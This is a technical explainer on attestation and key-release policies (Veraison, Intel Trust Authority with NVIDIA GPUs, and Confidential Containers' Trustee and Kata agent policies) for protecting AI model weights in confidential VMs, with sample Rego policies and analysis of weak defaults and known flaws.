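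Veraison's *policy* (2025) describes step 4. The policy engine receives the name of the scheme, the scheme's result, the claims from the evidence, the stored reference material and some details of the session. It returns a status and a vector, and reports an error if either is missing. The policy can replace the status or any number in the vector, which makes it an appraisal policy rather than a release policy.

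The documentation's example of a use for this power is to reject evidence that the scheme accepted, because the tenant has stricter requirements. But a policy can equally improve a verdict. A sample in Veraison's *pocli*, the project's command-line tool for managing policies, consists of a package line and one rule:

```
executables = APPROVED_RT
```

`APPROVED_RT` stands for the value 2. The rule has no conditions, so it marks the executables as approved on every machine, including one on which the scheme found malicious code. When a tenant adds a policy, Veraison checks little more than its syntax, and this rule is valid Rego. A key service that relies on somebody else's Veraison installation therefore trusts the tenant's policy as much as it trusts the hardware checks.

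The policy identifier in the EAR at least shows whether a tenant's policy was involved. `policy:TPM_ENACTTRUST` means that only the scheme of that name produced the verdict. If a tenant's policy then changed the verdict, the identifier ends with a slash and that policy's unique number. The 2025 library stores a single identifier, whereas the 2026 draft has a list, and the library still uses the older field names with dots. Trustee also issues EARs but uses a different profile name for the same format.

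Administrators can create policies with `pocli`. Each new policy becomes active immediately unless they choose otherwise, and only one policy per scheme can be active. Administrators can return to an earlier policy, or deactivate all of them so that the scheme alone determines the verdict. They cannot edit or delete a policy, so the rules behind an old verdict remain available. The management service in Veraison's *api* (2025) also has no delete operation, although the underlying storage code does. `pocli` sends no credentials unless its user configures a login method, so operators have to make sure that the service requires authentication.

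### Veraison in 2026

Veraison is still more a kit for building verifiers than a finished product. The project says its reference implementations will not be production quality, though others may build on them. Fossati and colleagues rate Veraison's Go library for EAR as alpha software and its C and Rust libraries as pre-alpha. According to Arm's *Use the verification service*, Linaro, which develops software for Arm processors, uses Veraison components in a public service that checks evidence from emulated CCA machines.

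Current work concerns machines whose parts need different verifiers, such as a server whose processor and GPU come from different makers. The IETF's *RATS Many-Verifiers* (2026) describes how several verifiers can appraise such a machine. In slides for the open-source conference FOSDEM, Veraison's developers presented a lead verifier that sends each piece of evidence to a suitable verifier, and a chain in which each verifier adds its partial verdict and passes the rest on. The IETF working group had not yet adopted the proposal. Voit and colleagues also list as unsolved the question of which proof of freshness a combined verdict should carry, since each verifier may have appraised its part at a different time.

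## How do Intel's and NVIDIA's verifiers appraise a processor and its GPUs together?

A company that rents a server with an NVIDIA GPU has to check evidence from two chip makers before it releases a key. Intel Trust Authority, Intel's hosted verifier, can appraise both in one request and return a single attestation token. The service opened to the public in September 2023 and gained full support for NVIDIA's H100 GPU in September 2024 (Intel, 2025).

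Intel checks the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). As Intel describes the process, NRAS checks the signatures and compares the GPU's measurements with a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM), a signed file of the values NVIDIA expects. NRAS then returns a signed token, and Intel copies its claims into its own token. A customer's policy therefore relies on NVIDIA's conclusions about the GPU. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel returns an error instead of a token, according to Intel (2026). The process fails closed, but an NRAS outage can stop a workload from getting its key.

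### A policy for one processor and one GPU

The first version of Intel's policy format tied each policy to one type of hardware. In the second version, V2, `input` has a section for each device: `input.tdx` for the processor, `input.nvgpu` for the GPUs and, on some machines, `input.tpm` for a TPM. One policy can check all of them and compare claims across sections. Intel gives three rule names a special meaning:

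- `match` decides the outcome. If a policy has a `match` rule, only that rule and the rules it refers to count. If it has none, every true-or-false rule in the policy must be true.
- `export` adds claims to the token, under the heading `policy_defined_claims`, whether or not the policy matches.
- `exportonmatch` adds claims only if the policy matches.

The following policy requires a sound TDX virtual machine and a sound GPU. The hashes are shortened.

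```
import rego.v1

default match := false

match if {
    tdx_ok
    gpu_ok
}

tdx_ok if {
    input.tdx.tdx_is_debuggable == false
    input.tdx.attester_tcb_status == "UpToDate"
    input.tdx.tdx_mrsignerseam == "0000"
    input.tdx.tdx_mrtd == "91eb"
    input.tdx.tdx_rtmr0 == "59dc"
    input.tdx.tdx_rtmr1 == "70c3"
    input.tdx.tdx_rtmr2 == "3142"
}

gpu_ok if {
    input.nvgpu.secboot == true
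    input.nvgpu.measres == "success"
    input.nvgpu["x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version"] == "590.48.01"
    checks := input.nvgpu["x-nvidia-attestation-detailed-result"]
    checks["x-nvidia-gpu-nonce-match"] == true
    checks["x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified"] == true
    checks["x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-signature-verified"] == true
    checks["x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-signature-verified"] == true
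}
```

Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026) defines the processor's claims. The first line of `tdx_ok` rules out debug mode. TCB stands for trusted computing base, the hardware, firmware and software that the protection depends on. "UpToDate" means the TCB has the latest patches and no known security advisory applies. The claim `tdx_mrsignerseam` identifies who signed the TDX module, Intel's software that manages protected machines. Checking the signer lets Intel update the module without breaking the policy. A check on the module's own hash, `tdx_mrseam`, would fail after every update.

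The last four lines identify the guest. `tdx_mrtd` covers the machine's initial contents, `tdx_rtmr0` the configuration of its virtual firmware, `tdx_rtmr1` the boot loader and kernel, and `tdx_rtmr2` the software that Intel calls the OS application. In `gpu_ok`, `measres` is the result of comparing the GPU's measurements with the manifests, and the `rim-signature-verified` claims show that the manifests for the driver and the GPU's firmware (VBIOS) were genuine. If the request contains no GPU evidence, `input.nvgpu` is missing, so `gpu_ok` is undefined and `match` keeps its default of false.

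The `match` rule also makes it easy to lose a check. If somebody deletes the line `gpu_ok` from its body, Intel still evaluates the `gpu_ok` rule further down, but the result no longer affects the outcome. A reviewer has to start at `match` and follow its references to see which checks affect the outcome.

Exports are useful when a key service expects a measurement under a different name. But `export` works even for a machine that failed, so a key service should never treat the presence of an exported claim as approval. In Rego, an object with one undefined value is itself undefined, so a single missing claim can remove the whole export. Policies can also export fixed text, such as an application's API key in Intel's example. However, Intel warns against storing secrets in its service, because every administrator of the customer's account can read the policy. Anyone who handles the token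 can also read the value, because the token is signed but not encrypted.

Intel permits only `count`, `object.keys`, `object.subset`, three time functions and the basic comparisons in a policy. None of these can split or search text, so a policy cannot separate the numbers in a driver version and compare them. It can compare two versions as text, but then "1000.10" comes before "590.48", so the safest rule is to list the exact versions.

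A customer can keep ten policies per subscription and apply up to ten to one request. Intel's *Policy management* also requires a policy uploaded with the command-line tool to be smaller than 10 KB. A TDX measurement has 96 hexadecimal digits, so one policy can hold about a hundred of them, which is enough for a fleet with a few standard images but not for one where every machine boots something different. For Google Cloud machines, a policy can instead use Google's published `tdx_mrtd` values, which Intel has updated automatically since June 2025. This saves the customer work, but Google then decides which virtual firmware is acceptable.

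### Several GPUs

The policy above reads the GPU's claims directly under `input.nvgpu`, which works only for the older kind of request with a single GPU. Intel has deprecated that kind. The newer kind has a field called `evidence_list`, which can contain evidence from one to eight GPUs, and it produces a differently shaped input:

```
"nvgpu": {
  "x-nvidia-overall-att-result": false,
  "claim_details": {
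    "GPU-0": {"measres": "success", "secboot": true, ...},
    "GPU-1": {"measres": "comparison-fail", "secboot": true, ...}
  }
}
```

This fragment follows an example from Intel in which the second GPU runs versions that do not match its manifests. The overall result is false because one GPU failed. Under the older policy, `input.nvgpu.secboot` would be undefined and the machine would fail even if both GPUs were sound. For a server with eight GPUs, the rule becomes:

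```
gpu_ok if {
    input.nvgpu["x-nvidia-overall-att-result"] == true
    gpus := input.nvgpu.claim_details
    count(gpus) == 8
    count({gpus[name].ueid | some name in object.keys(gpus)}) == 8
    every name in object.keys(gpus) {
        gpus[name].secboot == true
        gpus[name].dbgstat == "disabled"
        gpus[name].measres == "success"
        gpus[name]["x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version"] == "590.48.01"
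        gpus[name]["x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match"] == true
    }
}
```

The first `count` stops an empty or short list from passing. The second counts only distinct GPU identifiers, so eight copies of one GPU's report do not pass as eight GPUs. For a server with one GPU, both numbers become 1. Intel's documentation calls this format V3 in one place and V4 in another, so a policy author should test the policy against a real token rather than rely on the version number.

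### A token does not mean that the machine passed

By default, Intel issues a token even if the machine fails every policy the customer wrote. The token lists the policies the machine passed in `policy_ids_matched` and the ones it failed in `policy_ids_unmatched`.

| Situation | Token issued? | Lists in the token |
|---|---|---|
| Every specified policy matches | Yes | All policies under matched |
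| A specified policy does not match | Yes, unless the request sets `PolicyMustMatch` to true | The failed policy under unmatched |
| Nobody specified a policy | Yes | Neither list |
| Intel's built-in policy fails | No, the service returns an error | None |

A key service that checks only the token's signature will therefore release keys to machines that failed. In April 2024, Intel introduced the `PolicyMustMatch` option, which makes its attestation service issue a token only if every specified policy matches.

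The built-in policy applies to every request, and customers can neither see nor change it. For a TDX machine, it checks that the quoting software, which produces and signs the evidence, is genuine and current. It does not check the guest or the platform's patch level, so a token can be issued for an out-of-date processor. One of Intel's sample tokens, issued in June 2026 with no customer policy applied, gives the processor's status as "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories that apply to it. Intel tells customers never to rely on the built-in policy alone.

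The choice of policies is a weak point. A customer can attach policies to the API key that authorises requests, or name them in each request. According to Intel's *Relying party integration guide* (2023), policies named in a request replace the attached ones. In the passport model, the workload makes the request, so a compromised workload could name only the most permissive policy in the account, or leave out `PolicyMustMatch`, and still receive a valid token.

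The key service can protect itself by looking for the ID of a specific policy in the matched list. Checking that the unmatched list is empty or missing is not enough, because a token from a request without any policies has no unmatched list either. The key service should also check the signature, expiry time, nonce and debug flag. It should verify the signature with keys downloaded from Intel's published address, not from the address in the token's header, which a forger could point at their own keys.

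### Do the GPUs belong to the machine?

The policy shows that an acceptable TDX machine and acceptable GPUs exist, but not that they are connected. Intel's client collects the two kinds of evidence separately, and Intel allows for the GPU to be in a remote server. The nonces do not help much, since a nonce shows when a device signed its report but not where the device was.

Suppose the host's operator attaches a tampered GPU to the company's virtual machine and keeps a sound one in another server. If the operator can get the sound GPU to sign the right nonce and substitute its report for the tampered GPU's, the evidence will satisfy every line of the policy. The weights may still be safe, because the guest and its GPU exchange keys to set up an encrypted channel, and a well-designed guest would refuse to send anything to a GPU it could not authenticate. But the policy does not test whether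 the guest does this.

To prove that the processor and GPU are connected, the processor's signature has to cover the GPU's evidence, as it does in Trustee. The guest also has to check that the GPU that signed the evidence is the one at the other end of its encrypted channel. The verifier can rely on that check only if it has measured and approved the software that performs the check.

Customers can build something similar from Intel's existing fields. A guest may attach up to 1 MiB of its own data to a request, and Intel checks that data against a hash in the processor's signed report before copying it into the token. The guest could attach the unique identifier of every GPU it has an encrypted channel with, and the key service could compare these identifiers with the `ueid` claims in the GPU section. The key service should make this comparison because Intel does not let policies read the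 attached data.

Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are working on a standard way to report the connection. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a token for TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Azure. The token uses the EAR format and adds an optional claim, `ear_all_submods_bound`, which is "true" if the components are provably bound to each other and otherwise "false" or "unknown". These values are text, so a Rego rule has to compare the claim with `"true"`.

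The draft doesn't specify how a verifier should establish the binding, so two verifiers could report "true" on different grounds. Under its trust model, the relying party should release secrets only if all components are bound and trusted, and nobody may add a GPU after the machine starts. Kostal and colleagues also assume that GPUs don't share confidential data directly with each other over links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Deployments that split a large model across several GPUs often depend on such traffic, and those that do would fall outside the profile.

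In the draft's sample token, the processor's patch status is "OutOfDate" and two advisories apply to it, but the record's status is affirming and `hardware` is 2 rather than 32, the vocabulary's value for known vulnerabilities. A key service that requires current patches would also have to check the detailed patch status.

### Intel's model-key demonstration

Intel published a working example of key release for an AI model in April 2024, a few months before it supported GPUs. The code that Intel (2024) describes runs in two containers, one for the workload on a TDX machine and one for the key broker. It follows the passport model:

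1. The workload creates an RSA key pair. The public half is the wrapping key, which goes into the request as the workload's own data.
2. Intel Trust Authority appraises the evidence and returns a token that contains the wrapping key.
3. The workload sends the token to the key broker and asks for the key to the encrypted model.
4. The broker compares values in the token with the reference values in its release policy. If they agree, it asks a separate key manager for the model's key.
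5. The key manager applies a policy of its own and, if that allows it, hands over the key.
6. The broker encrypts the model's key with a fresh symmetric key, encrypts that symmetric key with the wrapping key, and sends both to the workload.
7. The workload unwraps the symmetric key, then the model's key, and decrypts the model.

The verifier, the broker and the key manager can therefore each apply their own policy before the machine receives the key. This separation lets a company add attestation in front of an existing key manager, but anyone investigating a refusal may have to check all three policies.

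The demonstration shows the sequence well but is a poor template for production. To keep the set-up simple, Intel gives the workload the key broker's administrator password, so anyone who reads the workload's settings can log in to the broker as its administrator. The demonstration also skips certificate checks on the connection to the broker and uses a key manager that Intel says nobody should trust with real secrets. For production, Intel supports HashiCorp Vault instead. The demonstration involves no GPU, so it does not address which GPU receives the decrypted weights.

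### Appraisal by the relying party

A relying party can also appraise evidence with software it runs itself. NVIDIA's attestation SDK, which reached version 1.0.0 in January 2026 according to NVIDIA, checks GPUs and the NVSwitch chips that connect them, locally or by sending the evidence to NRAS. In either case, the relying party can then apply a Rego policy, which the SDK evaluates with Regorus, according to NVIDIA's *Relying Party Policy*.

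The conventions differ from Intel's. NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* requires the package name `policy` and a rule called `nv_match`, and `input` is a plain list with one entry per device. A policy for a machine with one GPU could be:

```
package policy

import rego.v1

default nv_match := false

nv_match if {
    count(input) == 1
    every device in input {
        device["x-nvidia-device-type"] == "gpu"
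        device.secboot == true
        device.measres == "success"
    }
}
```

If `nv_match` is not true, the SDK reports the attestation as failed, so a caller that checks the return code doesn't need the matched and unmatched lists. The comparison with "success" is necessary because NVIDIA's own example has only `result.measres` on that line, which succeeds for any text, including "comparison-fail".

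The SDK also has an evidence policy, which uses settings rather than Rego to control how strictly the SDK checks evidence before producing claims. By default, according to NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy*, each certificate's online status must be "good" and the reply must contain the right nonce. Relaxing these settings weakens every Rego policy that runs afterwards, even if the text of those policies stays the same.

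For processors, Intel publishes the DCAP Appraisal Engine, a Linux library that appraises evidence from TDX and from SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting part of a program. The relying party supplies its rules as signed JSON, in two parts. The identity policy describes the acceptable guest, and a tool can generate a first version from a running machine. The platform policy describes the acceptable state of the processor and its firmware. For example:

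```
"accepted_tcb_status": ["UpToDate", "OutOfDate"],
"platform_grace_period": 10368000,
"collateral_grace_period": 0
```

This policy accepts platforms that are behind on patches for up to 120 days, written in seconds, after the date of their current patch level. In the sample token with the outdated processor, that date is May 14, 2025, so the policy would have stopped accepting the machine in September 2025, nine months before Intel issued the token.

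The last line concerns collateral, the signed data in which Intel lists patch levels and revoked certificates. Raising this number is risky because a platform owner could keep using collateral from before the latest security update, in which an unpatched machine still counts as "UpToDate". Intel (2024) describes this as a deliberate option for owners who need more time. Intel Trust Authority, by contrast, always uses the latest patch data.

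When the appraisal runs locally, neither Intel Trust Authority nor NRAS can issue a false verdict, and an outage of either service does not by itself prevent an appraisal. The relying party must still trust Intel and NVIDIA as chip makers, because they certify the hardware's keys and publish the reference values and revocations. A local verifier still has to obtain that material. For example, when Intel Trust Authority runs NVIDIA's verifier locally, it still fetches the manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA.

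In exchange, the relying party has to protect and update the computer that runs the verifier. If the SDK runs inside the workload's own machine, a compromised workload can report success, so a remote key service cannot rely on the result. The key service should itself appraise the evidence it receives. NVIDIA's command-line tool accepts evidence from a file for this purpose, as NVIDIA's *Command Reference* shows.

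The DCAP engine has a similar problem with its policies. Unless the engine runs inside a TEE, Intel requires an audit after each appraisal to confirm which policy the engine applied. On a public cloud, the provider normally writes and signs the platform policy, and Intel expects the customer to read and accept it. The engine also allows customers to supply their own platform policy, and those who run the verifier to avoid trusting the provider should do so.

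Customers can check the hosted service to some extent. Intel runs the components of Trust Authority in TEEs and includes their identifiers in each token. Intel's command-line tool uses these identifiers to compare the components' measurements with a list of approved ones. This comparison can reveal altered software, though Intel wrote both the software and the tool. The hosted service may be the better choice for a customer who worries mainly about the cloud provider, since that customer already trusts Intel to make the processor.

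Neither local tool covers the whole machine, because the SDK accepts evidence only from NVIDIA devices and the DCAP engine handles only Intel's evidence. A company that uses both receives two separate verdicts. Its key service has to require both and check for itself that the GPUs are attached to the machine requesting the key.

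## How does Confidential Containers decide which workload receives which secret?

A company that combines Intel's and NVIDIA's local tools still has to build a key service that requires both checks to pass. Confidential Containers already has one, called Trustee. It uses one Rego policy to appraise a processor and its GPUs in a single exchange, then another to decide whether to release the secret. A third Rego policy runs inside the guest and limits what the host can make the guest do once it has the secret. The weights are safe only if all three policies are sound, and the project's default policies for releasing secrets and controlling the guest are too permissive for production.

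### The exchange between a guest and Trustee

Trustee consists of three services, as Confidential Containers' *Architecture* explains. Guests talk only to the key broker service, which forwards their evidence to the attestation service. The attestation service checks the evidence against expected measurements from the reference value provider service and issues a token in the EAR format. The key broker service can store secrets itself, fetch them from an external key manager or generate them on demand, and it applies its release policy in each case.

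Ma, Hunt, Zhang and colleagues define the messages in *KBS Attestation Protocol*:

1. The guest contacts the key broker at `/kbs/v0/auth` and names its type of TEE, for example `tdx`.
2. The key broker replies with a nonce and a session cookie.
3. The guest generates a key pair and sends its evidence to `/kbs/v0/attest`, along with a short document that contains the nonce and the public key. The hardware's signature covers the hash of that document, which makes the public key a wrapping key.
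4. If the evidence is valid, the key broker returns an attestation token.

The guest can now request secrets by path, for example `/kbs/v0/resource/models/key/translator`. The last three parts are the secret's repository, type and tag, and the secret's owner chooses them. If the release policy allows the request, the key broker encrypts the secret with a fresh symmetric key and encrypts that key with the wrapping key. The guest gets error 401 if it has not attested and 403 if it has attested but is not allowed to have the secret, so an operator can tell which check failed.

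Most guests need several secrets, and the cookie saves them from attesting again for each one. For longer sessions, or for secrets held by another service, the guest presents the token instead. The token can include the wrapping key, which Trustee uses to encrypt its reply so that only the original guest can decrypt it, even if a thief presents the token. Another service that accepts Trustee's tokens has the same protection only if it also encrypts its replies with that key.

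The attestation policy runs when the guest attests, but the resource policy runs at every request for a secret. Withdrawing a reference value therefore has no effect on a guest's existing token, which lasts eight hours in the protocol's example. A stricter resource policy blocks the guest's next request, so in an emergency the administrator should change that policy first.

The exchange runs over HTTPS so that the guest can check the key broker's identity. Without this check, an impostor could give the guest its own key or configuration. The guest needs the broker's certificate for the check, but the protocol does not specify how the guest gets it.

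### From claims to a tier

Before any policy runs, a module written for the particular hardware checks the signature on the evidence and extracts the claims. The attestation policy then turns the claims into AR4SI's trustworthiness numbers. Red Hat's *7.13. 配置信任值、策略和 secret*, a chapter from the Chinese edition of its documentation, contains a complete attestation policy. Its rules for TDX machines look like this when shortened and slightly rearranged:

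```
package policy

import rego.v1

default executables := 33
default hardware := 97
default configuration := 36

body := input.tdx.quote.body

executables := 3 if {
    body.rtmr_1 in data.reference.rtmr_1
    body.rtmr_2 in data.reference.rtmr_2
}

hardware := 2 if {
    body.mr_seam in data.reference.mr_seam
    body.tcb_svn in data.reference.tcb_svn
    body.mr_td in data.reference.mr_td
}

configuration := 2 if {
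    input.tdx.td_attributes.debug == false
    body.xfam in data.reference.xfam
}
```

The first two rules use the TDX measurements introduced earlier with Intel's claims. The kernel measurement falls under `executables`, and those of the TDX module and virtual firmware fall under `hardware`. The last rule requires debugging to be off and the guest to use an approved set of optional processor features, listed in the `xfam` claim.

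All three defaults are unfavourable: 33 and 36 are warnings, and 97 is contraindicated. Each rule replaces its default only if every comparison in its body holds. The machine's overall status then follows its worst number:

| TDX machine | `executables` | `hardware` | `configuration` | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matches | 3 | 2 | 2 | Affirming |
| Unregistered kernel | 33 | 2 | 2 | Warning |
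| Debugging on | 3 | 2 | 36 | Warning |
| Unregistered TDX module | 3 | 97 | 2 | Contraindicated |
| No reference values registered | 33 | 97 | 36 | Contraindicated |

This design fails closed, because a missing claim, a mistyped name or an empty list of reference values makes a comparison undefined or false, which leaves the bad default in place. A new installation of Red Hat's Trustee starts with an empty list, as in the last row, according to *Chapter 3. Configure* in Red Hat's Trustee manual. Administrators fill the list with expected measurements that the `veritas` tool generates.

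The defaults also prevent the problem in the EAR draft's Arm example, where a machine had an affirming status although nobody had checked its software. They always assign a number to each of the three claims, so an affirming status means that all three checks succeeded. A policy written from scratch may not guarantee this, since Confidential Containers' *Attestation Policy (Developing)* only requires a policy to return at least one of AR4SI's eight claims.

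The treatment of debugging is more questionable, because a machine with debugging on gets only a warning even though the host's operator can read the guest's memory. A release policy that refuses contraindicated machines but accepts warnings would give this machine the weights. Such a release policy needs a stricter attestation policy, for instance one with the extra rule `configuration := 96 if input.tdx.td_attributes.debug == true`.

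The example is more lenient about settings for AMD machines. The `configuration` claim is 2 if debugging and migration are off and settings such as simultaneous multithreading match the reference values. If debugging and migration are off but the other settings don't match, a fallback sets the claim to 3. Both values are affirming, so a company that requires a particular multithreading setting has to remove the fallback or test for 2 in its release policy.

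Trustee evaluates a policy separately for each device and gives each its own record in the token. Red Hat's version has one attestation policy for processors and another for GPUs, and by default it sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote service, as Intel Trust Authority does. Trustee then applies the GPU policy to the claims NVIDIA returns, so the administrator doesn't have to register GPU measurements.

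### From a tier to a secret

The resource policy receives the token as `input` and the path of the requested secret in `data`. Confidential Containers' *Policies* describes four ready-made policies that come with Trustee's command-line client. They differ in how they treat real machines and the sample attester, a program that produces fake evidence so developers can test Trustee without a TEE.

| Built-in policy | Fake evidence from the sample attester | Real TEE, contraindicated | Real TEE, affirming |
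|---|---|---|---|
| `--allow-all` | Release | Release | Release |
| `--default` | Refuse | **Release** | Release |
| `--affirming` | Refuse, unless the attestation policy affirms it | Refuse | Release |
| `--deny-all` | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The default policy excludes only the sample attester. Every machine in the earlier table would get the key, including the one with debugging on and the one with an unregistered TDX module. A stranger's machine would also get it if it could reach the key broker. A developer who tests the default policy with fake evidence, as in NVIDIA's quickstart guide, sees a refusal and could easily conclude that the policy is strict.

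None of the four policies reads the path. Even under `--affirming`, a workload that qualifies for one secret qualifies for all of them. A company with several models has to write its own rule, such as this one:

```
package policy

import rego.v1

default allow := false

allow if {
    data.plugin == "resource"
    data["resource-path"] == ["models", "key", "translator"]
    cpu := input.submods.cpu0
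    cpu["ear.status"] == "affirming"
}
```

The first line in the body limits the rule to stored secrets, because the key broker applies the same policy to every plugin that can answer a request. The second line limits it to one secret. The rule refers to `ear.status` because Trustee still uses the older EAR field names with dots.

Suppose two TDX machines request the translator's key. The first matches every reference value and gets 3, 2 and 2. Its status is affirming and all four lines hold, so the key broker releases the key. If it then requests `models/key/medical`, the second line fails and the broker denies the request. The second machine runs an unregistered kernel, so it gets 33, 2 and 2. Its status is a warning, so the last line fails and it receives neither key.

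On a server with a GPU, this rule would not check the attestation result for the GPU. The company should add a line that also requires an affirming status in the GPU's record.

Red Hat offers two profiles instead of the four client options. "Permissive" allows all requests and is meant for testing. "Restricted" requires HTTPS and checks attestation tokens. Red Hat says that this profile also enforces access controls, but its description doesn't list them, so an administrator should read the resource policy that the profile generates before storing a real key.

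Confidential Containers separates the attestation policy from the resource policy because the first depends on how the guest boots and the second on the workload. The signature checks that run before both depend only on the hardware and seldom change, so the project writes them in Rust. The resource policy should need only the generic numbers from the attestation policy, so a company that adds AMD servers to its Intel fleet must register new reference values but can keep its release rules.

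In practice, the separation is incomplete because neither the generic numbers nor the default measurements identify a workload. Confidential Containers therefore warns of "evidence factory" attacks when a guest lets its containers request attestation reports, because a container that requests a report can choose what goes into its free field. An attacker could start the standard guest, run their own container in it, and obtain evidence containing the company's nonce and the attacker's wrapping key. The rule above would then release the translator's key to the attacker.

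### Orders from the host

To exclude this attacker, the evidence has to cover what runs in the guest after it boots. This is difficult because the host still controls the containers. Kubernetes, the system that Confidential Containers extends, starts containers in groups called pods, and software called Kata Containers puts each pod in its own virtual machine. A program on the host, the Kata shim, sends the Kata agent inside the guest instructions to create containers, copy files and run commands. A hostile operator could use these routine instructions to start a container that sends the weights elsewhere.

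Kulke (2025), in *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes*, compares three ways to prevent this. One is to lock down Kubernetes, but its interface is huge and keeps growing. Another is to log every order for a verifier to replay, but some TEEs have no register that software can extend while the guest runs, and some orders contain unpredictable values. Confidential Containers chose the third, a policy inside the guest that rejects all orders except those the workload needs.

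The policy is also written in Rego, with one rule name for each type of order. A minimal version for the translator might contain:

```
package agent_policy

default StartContainerRequest := true
default ExecProcessRequest := false
default CreateContainerRequest := false

CreateContainerRequest if {
    some storage in input.storages
    storage.source == "registry.example/translator@sha256:7d0e"
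}
```

The number after `sha256:`, shortened here, is a hash of the container image, so nobody can substitute another image under the same name. `ExecProcessRequest` controls whether the host can run commands in a container. Before carrying out any request, the agent evaluates the rule with the same name as the request. If that rule is undefined, the agent refuses the request, according to Kata Containers' *Kata Agent Policy*.

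This version is too weak for real use. It requires one of the container's storage sources to be the approved image but doesn't check the others, or the command that the container runs. The `genpolicy` tool writes a fuller policy from the file that describes the pod. Its output can be very long, partly because the policy has to allow for legitimate changes that Kubernetes makes to pods before starting them, such as adding environment variables. Kulke also points out that the policies don't record earlier orders, so they can't require a set-up container to finish before the main one starts. Work on policies that could do so was under way in 2025.

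### Binding the guest's policy to the evidence

The policy differs for every workload, while the guest image is the same for all of them, so the policy has to reach the guest separately. It travels in a document called init-data, which also contains settings such as the address of the key broker and, if needed, its certificate. Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* describes what happens to it:

1. The workload's owner writes the document and attaches it to the description of the pod.
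2. The host hashes the document and starts the guest with that hash in a field of the hardware's report. On TDX the field is `MRCONFIGID`, and on SEV-SNP it is `HOSTDATA`.
3. The Attestation Agent, a program in the guest, hashes the document it received. If the result differs from the hardware field, the pod does not start.
4. The attestation service also compares the document with the field and copies its contents into the token.
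5. The resource policy can then require particular contents, or a particular hash, before it releases a secret.

The last step is optional but essential, because steps 2 to 4 only check that the document matches the field, and the host supplies both. A hostile host can write its own init-data with a policy that allows everything, put the correct hash in the field, and start the guest without any error. The attestation policy from Red Hat's example doesn't read the field either, so this guest gets the same 3, 2 and 2 as the company's own. Trustee can distinguish the two guests only if a policy includes a rule about init-data.

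For TDX, the company can add two lines to the body of its release rule:

```
    ev := cpu["ear.veraison.annotated-evidence"]
    ev.tdx.quote.body.mr_config_id == "c40f"
```

The value `c40f` again stands for a longer hash, here the hash of the approved init-data. The init-data isn't secret, so a stranger can still copy it and start an identical guest. But that guest follows the company's agent policy, so it will run only the company's containers, and the key stays in protected memory. The stranger would be able to use the translator but not obtain its weights. If the company wants to prevent that use too, the application itself has to check who is using it.

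Policies can also compare individual init-data fields instead of the whole hash. Confidential Containers suggests using init-data to give each guest a unique identifier or a workload class. This makes it easy to tell a company's own guests apart, and changing another setting doesn't require a new release rule. However, the host controls any field the rule doesn't check. A rule that requires only the class "translator" would accept a document with that class and an agent policy that allows everything, so the rule has to check the agent policy too.

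According to *Initdata Specification*, the hash covers the whole document as written, so the same settings produce different hashes in JSON and in TOML, another text format. A 48-byte SHA-384 hash fits Intel's TDX field exactly, but AMD's field holds only 32 bytes, so the host cuts off the last 16. A release rule must contain the shortened hash for AMD machines and the full one for Intel machines. Machines that attest through a virtual TPM have no such field, so the Attestation Agent extends the hash into register 8 after launch.

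Init-data protects settings from changes but doesn't hide them, because the host sees the document in plain text. Red Hat's manual describes it as a place for "sensitive" data and lists a cryptographic key as one possible item. A public key would be safe there, but secrets belong in Trustee, which releases them only after attestation.

Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product that also uses Kata's policies, has this check built in. The workload's owner gives Contrast's central coordinator a list of permitted init-data documents, and the coordinator issues a certificate to a pod only after verifying that the pod's hardware field contains the hash of one of them. Trustee is more flexible, but a policy author who forgets the rule gets no warning, because every legitimate workload still receives its secrets.

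### Default policies for the agent

The default policy in the Kata project's documentation allows every request to the Kata agent. Red Hat used a similar default in OpenShift sandboxed containers, but concluded that customers might put it into production without noticing that administrators could still run commands inside their confidential pods. *Implement 'Secure by Default' Kata Agent Policy for all CoCo Deployments* records Red Hat's change to a restrictive default, which it completed for version 1.11. Administrators can now run commands in a new confidential pod or read its logs only if the pod's init-data contains a policy that allows it.

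Red Hat's documentation is still partly out of date. The version 1.12 configuration manual, *Chapter 3. Configure*, warns customers not to use "the default permissive" policy in production, but a note in the same chapter mentions a built-in policy that blocks commands and logs. A customer can check whether the default policy blocks commands by trying to run one in a newly started pod.

A restrictive default mainly prevents accidents. A hostile host can replace the default with its own init-data, so the release rule still has to check the hash.

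The sample policy in the 1.12 manual can also leave the key exposed to a hostile host. It blocks commands, reading from and writing to a container's input and output streams, and replacement of the policy while the guest runs, but it sets both `CreateContainerRequest` and `CopyFileRequest` to true without conditions. The host could therefore start a container of its choice beside the company's, and that container could request the key through the guest's local interface. Trustee would release the key because the guest and its init-data are approved. Checking signatures on container images can prevent this, but Red Hat leaves that check off by default. A policy from `genpolicy` that names the permitted images is a better starting point for a guest that will hold model weights.

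### Flaws in the agent and its generated policies

A well-written policy protects the secret only if the agent enforces it. In 2026, the Kata project fixed two flaws in how the agent enforces policies and one in the policies that `genpolicy` produces.

The most serious flaw involved copying files into the guest. NVD (2026), the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes CVE-2026-41326 as an oversight in the policy for `CopyFileRequest`, and perhaps also in the code that carries out the copy. A hostile host could write to any location in the workload's image, overwrite programs there and use them to extract data. OSV's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026) attributes the flaw to symbolic links, files that redirect to another location, and rates its severity 8.2 out of 10. Checking the requested path was not enough, because a link could send the data somewhere else. The flaw affected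 Kata Containers 3.4.0 to 3.28.0 and Confidential Containers from 0.9.0 until 0.20.0, and Kata 3.29.0 fixed it. Red Hat notes that pods without a shared file system cannot work without `CopyFileRequest`, so blocking it by default would not have been an easy fix.

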